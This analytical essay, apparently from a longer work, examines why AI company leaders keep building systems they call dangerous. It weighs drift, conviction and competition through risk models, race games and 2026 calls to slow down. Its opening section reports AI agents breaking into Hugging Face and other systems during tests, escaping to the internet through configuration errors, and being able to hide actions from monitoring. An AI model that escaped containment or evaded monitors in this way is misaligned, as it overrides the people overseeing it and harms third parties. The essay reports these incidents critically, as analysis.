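During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It later deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role. The company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor every test or training run in which a model could use tools.

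OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it already used for its customers would have prevented the incident. If its own assessment is right, the company had the necessary protection but had not applied it to its test.

There was probably a sensible reason for this. Under the 2025 framework, staff are supposed to test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to see the most an attacker could get out of it. Someone who does this removes one layer of protection for the sake of safety and then relies on the others, such as isolation of the test and monitoring, which may be another team's job. Rasmussen described the same problem in systems with layered defences.

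The incidents at other companies had similarly mundane causes. According to Axios, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access during testing in which they had accidentally been given internet access, so they did not have to escape from a sealed environment. At Meta, an outside testing company set up a test wrongly, and a model in development got into a third party's system. A company that contracts out its testing is even less likely to notice a faulty setting.

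OpenAI tightened its controls in August, but in September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI then had agents try to break out of its research systems, and that the agents found more misconfigurations and unknown software flaws. Rasmussen warned that fixing the cause of one accident removes only one trigger, and the second escape is consistent with that warning.

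The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It found these cases during a review that began after July, so some organisations may have learned months late about activity that OpenAI itself had not noticed at the time.

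### What would show that this was drift

Nobody accepted the risks that led to these incidents, although the leaders of these companies have publicly accepted others. A chief executive who gives a 25 per cent chance of things going very badly has not thereby agreed to run a test with the wrong network settings. The incidents resemble the Titan's last dives in this respect.

That makes the incidents the best candidates for drift in the AI companies' record, but they do not yet establish it. Drift means change over time, and a wrongly configured test may just be a mistake. Settling the matter would take a dated history of how each company set up its tests, which runs it monitored and what exceptions it allowed. If the controls weakened through many small changes, each saving some time or money, the migration model would fit well. In its August post, OpenAI describes which runs it was monitoring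 when the agents broke into Hugging Face, but does not say whether the coverage had once been wider.

Coverage can also shrink without anyone weakening a control. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent tasks a week and monitors 800 of them. If a year later it runs 4,000 a week and still monitors 800, the share it monitors has fallen from 80 to 20 per cent.

Failures can also happen because the safety boundary moves toward a company whose behaviour has not changed, though the older drift models mostly leave this out. The thread on an aircraft's jackscrew wears down as maintenance slips, but the forces on the tail stay much the same. By contrast, AI models become more capable every few months, so a test environment that could contain last year's model may not contain this year's. OpenAI's experience in July, when a new model failed in ways that the existing tests had not detected, fits this explanation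 at least as well as it fits decay. The margin shrinks in both cases, but the remedies differ. A company whose controls have decayed needs to restore them, while one whose models have outgrown sound controls needs stronger ones before it trains the next model.

Records of earlier, smaller escapes would help distinguish normalization from ignorance. If staff had seen agents stray outside their limits before July and had come to treat this as a harmless nuisance, their response would closely resemble NASA engineers' treatment of damaged seals. If nobody had looked, the fault was in the monitoring. The unauthorised activity affecting more than 100 organisations is the obvious place to search, because each case has a date and the logs may record whether anyone saw it.

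OpenAI's reading of its framework in February may also have affected what happened in July. The company had decided that its models needed safeguards against misalignment only if they could also act alone for long periods. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, had the same High rating in cybersecurity as GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI applied the same reading to Sol, and used it to justify running tests with less protection, then a deliberate decision about how to read the framework helped to produce a failure that nobody chose. There may be no connection, because the requirement concerned large-scale internal use and OpenAI may not have thought it covered tests. Internal records of how the company classified Sol, and of who approved the test settings, would probably show whether there was one.

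## The explanation from conviction

The simplest explanation for why AI leaders keep building something they call dangerous is that they have thought about it and believe they are right to. On this view, a chief executive who gives a 25 per cent chance of disaster and carries on accepts the risk because he thinks the world would be worse off if he stopped. The leaders' own writings support this explanation up to a point, since they contain real reasons, some of them good. But his judgement depends on a few quantities that nobody can measure and that an AI company is badly placed to judge.

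### The reasons the companies give

According to the replaceability argument, abstaining changes little because someone else, perhaps less careful, would build the technology anyway. According to the benefits argument, advanced AI would do enough good to be worth some chance of catastrophe. People often conflate the two, but if every other developer stopped, someone who relied only on replaceability would have to stop too, while someone who relied on the benefits could continue.

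Amodei puts the replaceability argument most plainly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". If one company does not build it, he writes, others will do so nearly as fast, and if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei's main remedy for the race between countries is to deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the equipment for making them. This would give democratic countries a few years' lead, and they could use part of it to build AI more carefully. Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act decisively.

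OpenAI has relied more on the benefits. Its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that the upside was so great that it did not believe it "possible or desirable" for society to stop developing AGI forever. The claim that stopping is impossible is close to the replaceability argument, and the claim that it is undesirable is the benefits argument, so a critic who refutes one still has to answer the other. Amodei also uses both arguments. He calls a halt untenable and expects "a hugely better world on the other side" if people overcome the risks.

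OpenAI's sentence also rules out only a permanent halt, so it does not show that a ten-year pause would be wrong. OpenAI's separate argument for continuing in the meantime was that releasing weaker systems step by step gives society time to adapt and lets developers learn from mistakes while the stakes are low. The company promised to operate as if the risks were existential, and to significantly change its plans for releasing models if the balance of benefit and harm shifted.

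Anthropic's founding rationale relies little on replaceability. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company might have preferred a transition to advanced AI that took centuries. It says a major reason the company exists is that safety research needs the most capable models. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the evidence needed to convince people will probably have to come from large models.

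When Anthropic first described its bet, it set out three scenarios, one of which would require abandoning the bet. In the optimistic scenario, existing safety methods are already mostly good enough, and what the company does matters less. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but hard work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable, so people "must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and Anthropic's role would be to gather the evidence and warn others.

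### Replaceability in numbers

As a hypothetical example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careful company stays out of the industry. If it enters, its better practice lowers the chance by 2 percentage points, perhaps because rivals copy its safety methods, but faster competition raises it by r points. The chance becomes 18 + r per cent, so entry lowers the risk only if r is below 2.

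The argument can therefore be sound. A founder who correctly thinks that r is 1 has a good reason to enter. She can also say, without contradicting herself, that there is a 19 per cent chance of disaster and that her company makes the world safer.

But r is much harder for her to judge than the 2 points. Her own company's research and caution produce the 2 points, and she sees that work every day. The r points come from other companies' decisions to approve a larger budget or shorten a test because of the new competitor. She can't observe most of these decisions or tell how fast her rivals would have moved without her. Her job, her shares and her reputation also depend on r being small.

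In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's rationale, Matuschak complains that Anthropic did not discuss anybody's incentives, or how its actions would affect other companies. He is mostly right. Anthropic did write that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, and it listed competitive races among the dangers. It also reported that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had prioritised safety research over releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. So Anthropic evidently took r seriously, but it did not estimate it. It admitted that working on AI might have biased its expectation of rapid progress, but it made no such admission about its view of its effect on rivals.

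Uncertainty about r can also change the answer. Suppose the founder thinks r is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5. Entry would then lower the risk in 40 per cent of cases, but raise it by half a percentage point on average. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that increase would mean 40 million expected deaths.

Even if potential founders' estimates of r were unbiased, those who started companies would tend to underestimate it, because people with low estimates are the ones who enter. Suppose r is 3, and ten potential founders estimate it independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each has about a 16 per cent chance of estimating r below 2. The chance that at least one of them does so, and starts a company, is about 82 per cent. The people whose better estimates kept them out are then not in the industry to argue with the founder.

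The industry's history suggests that several founders have reasoned this way. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Häggström (2025), recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence to benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and later xAI. Each group apparently thought it would develop AI more safely than the people already doing so, although only one company can be the most careful.

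Suppose three companies enter, and each expects to remove 2 percentage points of risk and add 1 by increasing competition. If all three are right, the risk falls from 20 to 17 per cent. If all three add their point but only the most careful company removes its 2, the risk rises to 21 per cent. A company can also reduce risk without being the most careful, for example by taking staff and customers from a less careful one. But its founders then need to know which company it will displace, and founders rarely say which one they expect that to be.

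The argument is also weakest for whichever company is ahead, because nobody can replace it while its lead lasts. Amodei seems to concede with the phrase "nearly as fast" that each company speeds things up a little.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

The economist Charles Jones has tried to work out when AI's benefits would be worth a risk of extinction. He started with a rough calculation, and the result surprised him, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute.

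Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who decides on everyone's behalf how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use makes consumption grow at rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). The planner chooses T to maximise e^(−δT) × u(c), where u(c) is the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from consuming c.

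The choice depends on how much a year of life is worth relative to a year's consumption. Jones writes this ratio as v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. In the United States, a typical estimate of the value of a year of life is about $250,000, and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the ratio is about 6.

Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 1 per cent of 6, or 6 per cent of a year's consumption. This is less than the gain, so the planner should start the AI. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent, and the planner should shut the AI down at once. The ratio rises above 6 as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption benefits them less. The planner should stop the AI when the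 ratio reaches g/δ, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 if the risk is 1 per cent.

How soon that happens depends on the utility function. Jones uses a standard one, u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ is 1, where c is consumption. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, which has a utility of zero. The parameter γ measures risk aversion. When γ is higher, the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption grows.

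| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted | Risk accepted if the yearly risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | None |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | None |

Jones says he made up the yearly risks, so none of these percentages should guide a real decision. Their sensitivity to the assumptions is more interesting. The acceptable risk falls from 33 to 4 per cent when γ rises from 1 to 2, and to zero when the yearly risk doubles. No AI leader could know whether the yearly risk is 1 or 2 per cent.

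When γ is above 1, there is also a limit to how much wealth can improve life. If today's American consumption is set at 1 and γ is 2, Jones's figures give u(c) = 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Infinite wealth would improve life by only a sixth, so a single gamble on it would be worthwhile only if the chance of extinction were below 1 in 7, or about 14 per cent. With γ at 3, the threshold is about 8 per cent. Amodei's 25 per cent also covers lesser disasters, but it would be above both thresholds if it referred only to extinction.

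Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to gamble than rich ones, since extra consumption matters more to them. With γ at 2, someone who consumes ten times the American average values a year of life at 69 times his annual consumption. He should accept a yearly risk of only about 1 in 700 in return for 10 per cent growth. By this reckoning, AI executives should be among the people most reluctant to gamble, so a wish for more personal consumption poorly explains why they do. They may want the benefits for other people, or something this model does not include, such as power or a much longer life.

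Jones's results are much less cautious if AI also cures diseases and reduces mortality. Those benefits are measured in lives, as the risk is, and they do not lose value as people get richer. Large risks can then be acceptable even at high levels of risk aversion.

The philosopher Bostrom (2026) takes this much further in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence: Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. He compares AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. He puts the average remaining life expectancy of people now alive at about 40 years. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy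 as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 per cent. A leader who expected cures for some diseases but not for ageing would have to use a figure like 20 years rather than 1,400.

Bostrom then considers delaying AI while safety research reduces the risk. About 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of delay. If the risk from AI is 20 per cent, each of them has lost an 80 per cent chance of a very long life. A year's delay therefore does about as much harm as 2 percentage points of added risk, and is worthwhile only if research lowers the risk by more than that. If the risk began at 50 per cent and research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay would be a little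 over nine years. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually under ten years, and often zero if the initial risk is low. In many cases he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised the paper in his newsletter under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). A summary isn't an endorsement, but people who make these decisions are clearly reading such arguments. However, the models cannot explain why the companies began, because both papers appeared afterwards.

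### What the models leave out

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive now. He says in a note above the forum version that he had planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of reducing existential risk as well, and that other important factors would also need to be considered. Counting future generations would change the answer enormously. Häggström cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom, based on conservative assumptions, that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion lives in expectation, more than everyone now alive. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

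Jones does include future people, but they don't change his result. He assumes the population stays constant forever, and future people gain from growth and lose from extinction in the same proportion as present people, so they cancel out. His simple model leaves out safety research, so the yearly risk stays the same however long the planner waits. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) ext extends Jones's model to include safety research. Houlden later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version a pause is best for some parameter values.

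Both papers also leave out the question of who decides. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI, and calls this "a big if". A company's leaders are in a different position from a planner deciding for society, since they keep an unusually large share of the gains while everyone shares the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. A 60-year-old executive who hopes to live for centuries has less time to wait than the average person, and far less than a child.

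### Staking other people's lives

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that is starting to open and suggests jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström says Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives are at risk.

Häggström accepts that some risks are small enough to take. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

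Häggström's main conclusion is that it is wrong to keep building more powerful AI while the companies cannot give meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. He also considers, more briefly, the objection that a few people have no right to stake everyone's lives without consent. He acknowledges that if consent means each person can refuse, a single refusal would stop any project that affects the whole public, including most dams and railways. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that anything short of a veto should not count as informed consent. Häggström therefore asks instead for democratic consent, meaning elections that centre on AI risk and an electorate that understands it. He thinks nobody has such consent at present.

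Bostrom's comparison with surgery suggests a better reply than the veto problem. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If AI could save many of them, a halt would also impose death on people who never agreed to it, so the lack of consent would not decide between halting and continuing.

This reply has some force, but the comparison is imperfect. A heart patient chooses only for himself, whereas an AI company would be choosing for everybody, including people who would rather keep their 40 years. If both building and halting need some kind of public agreement, that is a reason to let the public decide rather than the companies. OpenAI seemed to agree in 2023, when it wrote that major decisions about AGI should involve public consultation.

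The consent objection weakens the benefits argument much more than the replaceability argument. A company hardly needs other people's permission to lower the danger they face, but a company that raises the danger in order to cure diseases is asking them to risk their lives for something they may not want. A leader who relies on replaceability therefore has a stronger moral case, provided that r really is below 2.

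In *Full speed ahead*, a later essay on both papers, Häggström calls Bostrom's and Amodei's positions "AI accelerationism" and finds them abhorrent. The label seems too simple, since Bostrom often recommends a pause before deployment and Amodei wants to use export controls to gain time for more careful work.

### Whether a reasoned bet can drift

Founding a company is a discrete choice, unlike the gradual movement that Rasmussen described. The founders leave their jobs, raise money and write down their reasons. But their bet depends on premises, and pressure can change those premises without anyone deciding to take a worse bet.

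Suppose that when the careful company enters, its practice removes 2 points of risk and its presence adds 1 point (r). Each year, competition leads it to trim some safety work, which shrinks the reduction by a quarter of a point, and its success spurs its rivals a little more, which raises r by the same amount. After two years the company makes no difference to the risk, and after three it raises it by half a point. The founders can keep giving their original argument even as it stops being true. This is migration in Rasmussen's sense, although it began with a deliberate choice.

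The published reasons have changed too. In 2023 Anthropic was prepared to work toward halting AI progress if safety proved too hard. By 2026 Amodei thought that stopping or substantially slowing the technology was untenable, which makes a halt much harder to pursue. He may have judged the politics correctly, since he reports that US policymakers had largely rejected even the modest measures Anthropic proposed. He has since said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But a company that has become valuable by building AI has an obvious motive to conclude that a halt is impossible.

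The standard of evidence may also have moved. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, and said people should act as if they might be in the pessimistic one until they had sufficient evidence otherwise. Amodei wrote in 2026 that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed at the time. He was mainly discussing government rules, so he did not directly contradict the earlier text. But when the evidence is weak in both directions, the 2026 standard favours carrying on, where the 2023 standard favoured caution.

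A critical essay, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, illustrates this problem with an imaginary oil company that keeps pumping oil while promising to behave very well once climate change becomes a crisis. In this example, the company's profits might bias it toward waiting for a final proof that never comes. OpenAI's promise to change its plans if the balance shifted has the same weakness, because OpenAI did not say what would count as a shift.

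Premises can also shift toward caution. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, treated the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic. In a passage that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, OpenAI added that research could help decide "whether the whole field should slow development", and that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. The condition on deployment barely constrains OpenAI until it has such a system, and a slowdown of the whole field would not put it at a disadvantage.

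If conviction drives these leaders, they should act on evidence about their premises, even when doing so hurts their company. A leader driven mainly by competition would give up an advantage only if rivals did the same, and one with a fixed belief that AI must be built would find a reason to discount the evidence. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is weak evidence of conviction, because the company reported it itself and did not link it to any new sign of danger. The pauses of 2026 that followed safety failures are stronger evidence, but they were short. The evidence would be much stronger if a company said in advance which test result would make it stop, got that result while it was ahead, and then stopped for long enough to lose its lead.

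## The explanation from competition

Two companies can both keep hurrying even though they know they are making a catastrophe more likely and would prefer a slower race. They need not be reckless to do this, as long as each expects to lose the lead by slowing down alone and minds losing it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. In the replaceability argument, this rivalry is a reason why building AI is right. The explanation from competition is only that rivalry causes the behaviour, so it could be true even of leaders who think the industry as a whole is behaving badly.

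### A race between informed teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

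A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Commercial interest raises e even without hatred if the winner takes most of the customers.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. It also accepts an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, they never start.

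With μ set to 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners under those conditions and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

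Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that conditions are always safest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose by gambling, because it probably would not have won anyway. If all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only the precautions that its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, so with enmity at 0.5 a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of only 0.4.

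The model assumes that the teams know how much risk goes with each level of safety, which no AI company does. It also treats the race as a single choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance. The firms can race forever only if the risk of disaster is low, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. So information seems to encourage gambling in a race without an agreement, but to help rivals who want to agree on a pace, since they need to see what the others are doing.

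*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also separates the prize for beating rivals from two other causes of speed, impatience and the harm that a company's risks do to others. A company with no rivals might therefore still go too fast.

There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of strangers played rival companies for at least five rounds and chose safe or unsafe development in each. The player who had made the most progress at the end won. The main finding, that falling behind led players to choose unsafe development, is plausible, but nobody in such a game believes that an unsafe choice could kill people.

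### A game with two companies

The numbers in this example are invented. Two equally capable companies each choose to be careful or to hurry. The risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both are careful, 15 per cent if one hurries, and 25 per cent if both hurry. A company that hurries against a careful rival wins, and if both make the same choice, each wins half the time. As before, a company's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a catastrophe.

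| Company | Rival | Risk | Company's expected payoff | At e = 0 | At e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5% | 0.95 × (1 − e/2) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Hurries | Careful | 15% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Careful | Hurries | 15% | 0.85 × (1 − e) | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Hurries | Hurries | 25% | 0.75 × (1 − e/2) | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Whatever its rival does, a company does better by being careful at e = 0 and by hurrying at e = 0.5. At e = 0.5, both companies therefore hurry and end up with 0.56 each, when they could have had 0.71 if both had been careful. Hurrying also raises the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 25 per cent, and both companies know these figures when they choose.

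A leader does better by hurrying against a careful rival when 0.85 is more than 0.95 × (1 − e/2), which happens once e is above about 0.21. The threshold is the same against a rival who hurries. A leader with an enmity of 0.1 would therefore be careful even if the other company hurried, so fear of a reckless rival produces the race in this game only if the leaders also care a good deal about who wins.

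This complicates AI leaders' common claim that they would slow down if the others did. At e = 0.5, a leader can sincerely want an agreement that binds both companies. But if his rival slows down and nobody enforces the agreement, he still gains by hurrying. Real companies compete repeatedly and can retaliate, so an informal agreement might last for a while, though probably not if one of them thinks it is close to winning for good.

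The companies could also change the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A windfall clause is a company's promise to share extremely large profits. Suppose that, at e = 0.5, the winner had to give 0.17 of its prize to the loser. A safe win would then be worth 0.83 and a safe loss 0.67, and both companies would do better by being careful. This would help only if they were racing for money. A share of the profits would do little to reassure a leader who thinks his rival can't be trusted with the technology.

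### What people in the race have asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among those who signed. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. Reece (2026) quotes a line from the letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time".

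Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the lab employees who signed the open letter said no company could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said that OpenAI had helped to word the letter. OpenAI also endorsed it in a statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, but expected pacing to become necessary only "at some point in the future".

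Six weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he wanted to begin and that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could cause catastrophic damage. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

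Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to include authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second was harder because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver. He argued that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what someone in a prisoner's dilemma would want.

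Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the dangers of a model inside the company that built it. Hassabis also expressed support. Zuckerberg did not join them. ETV Bharat reported in September that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

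The US government refused. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and the Chinese newspaper Global Times as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development. A race between governments can have the same structure as one between companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Washington did take the smaller step of setting up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, and companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

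By early December the companies still had no binding common limit. When Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model on 30 November, he also set out principles for a federal law. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), one would make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve later ones, and another could stop them from training or releasing models past certain thresholds without adequate safeguards.

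On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards and a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit could rise over time. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also decided to publish a measure of its models' progress that it regards as commercially sensitive. UA.News observes that OpenAI did not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without specified consequences for violations, the proposal does not reduce the incentive to hurry.

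### Whether the calls are cheap

Many people suspect that a leader who calls for everyone to slow down gives up nothing by doing so. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was ahead when he called for a slowdown, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Slowing every company down would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. But this can't explain why Altman agreed, since on Karpf's account OpenAI was losing to Anthropic. Musk's support is harder to interpret, because Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres (International Business Times, *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*).

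Conditional promises deserve more suspicion. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, describes this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because one of its rivals would always refuse. The same complaint applies to the September replies. Once Trump had rejected a slowdown, any chief executive could support one with little risk that it would happen. A sincere leader in a prisoner's dilemma and a cynic would say the same thing, so readers can't tell them apart from their statements alone.

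Actions the companies took on their own are better evidence. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders could not verify Anthropic's delay, because they had not seen the original date and the company itself decides when to resume. The criticism is fair, but the post also gives a reason to believe in the delay. Anthropic had disclosed it in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The company must therefore have made the decision before its shares began trading.

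The size of the sacrifice is less certain. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is very substantial when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay itself. WPXI also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and a six-week delay slows such a company only slightly.

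The race model is consistent with both the delay and its modest size. In the model, when information is public, the leading team uses its lead, but no more than that, to improve safety. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic seems to have done as much for safety as it could without falling behind. Its revised safety policy makes much the same idea a rule by promising delay only while the company has a significant lead.

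Giving evaluators access is another test of a company's sincerity, because it is expensive and can embarrass the company. According to thezvi, the companies have given evaluators some access but less than they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Competition would also explain this shortfall, since a company has more to lose from leaked secrets when its rivals are only months behind.

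The testimony seems sincere enough to take seriously, especially when it comes from employees, because many of them presumably have pay or shares that depend on their company's success. It supports the claim that people in the industry feel trapped by competition, but it is much weaker evidence that they would slow down if competition eased.

### Competition and the cost gradient

Rasmussen's model already includes competition as the source of the cost gradient. So if competition explains why AI leaders carry on despite the risks they acknowledge, that explanation contradicts only the model's assumption that people do not see the safety boundary. That assumption matters to Rasmussen's preferred remedy, which is to make the boundary visible, but his account also allows for people who approach it knowingly.

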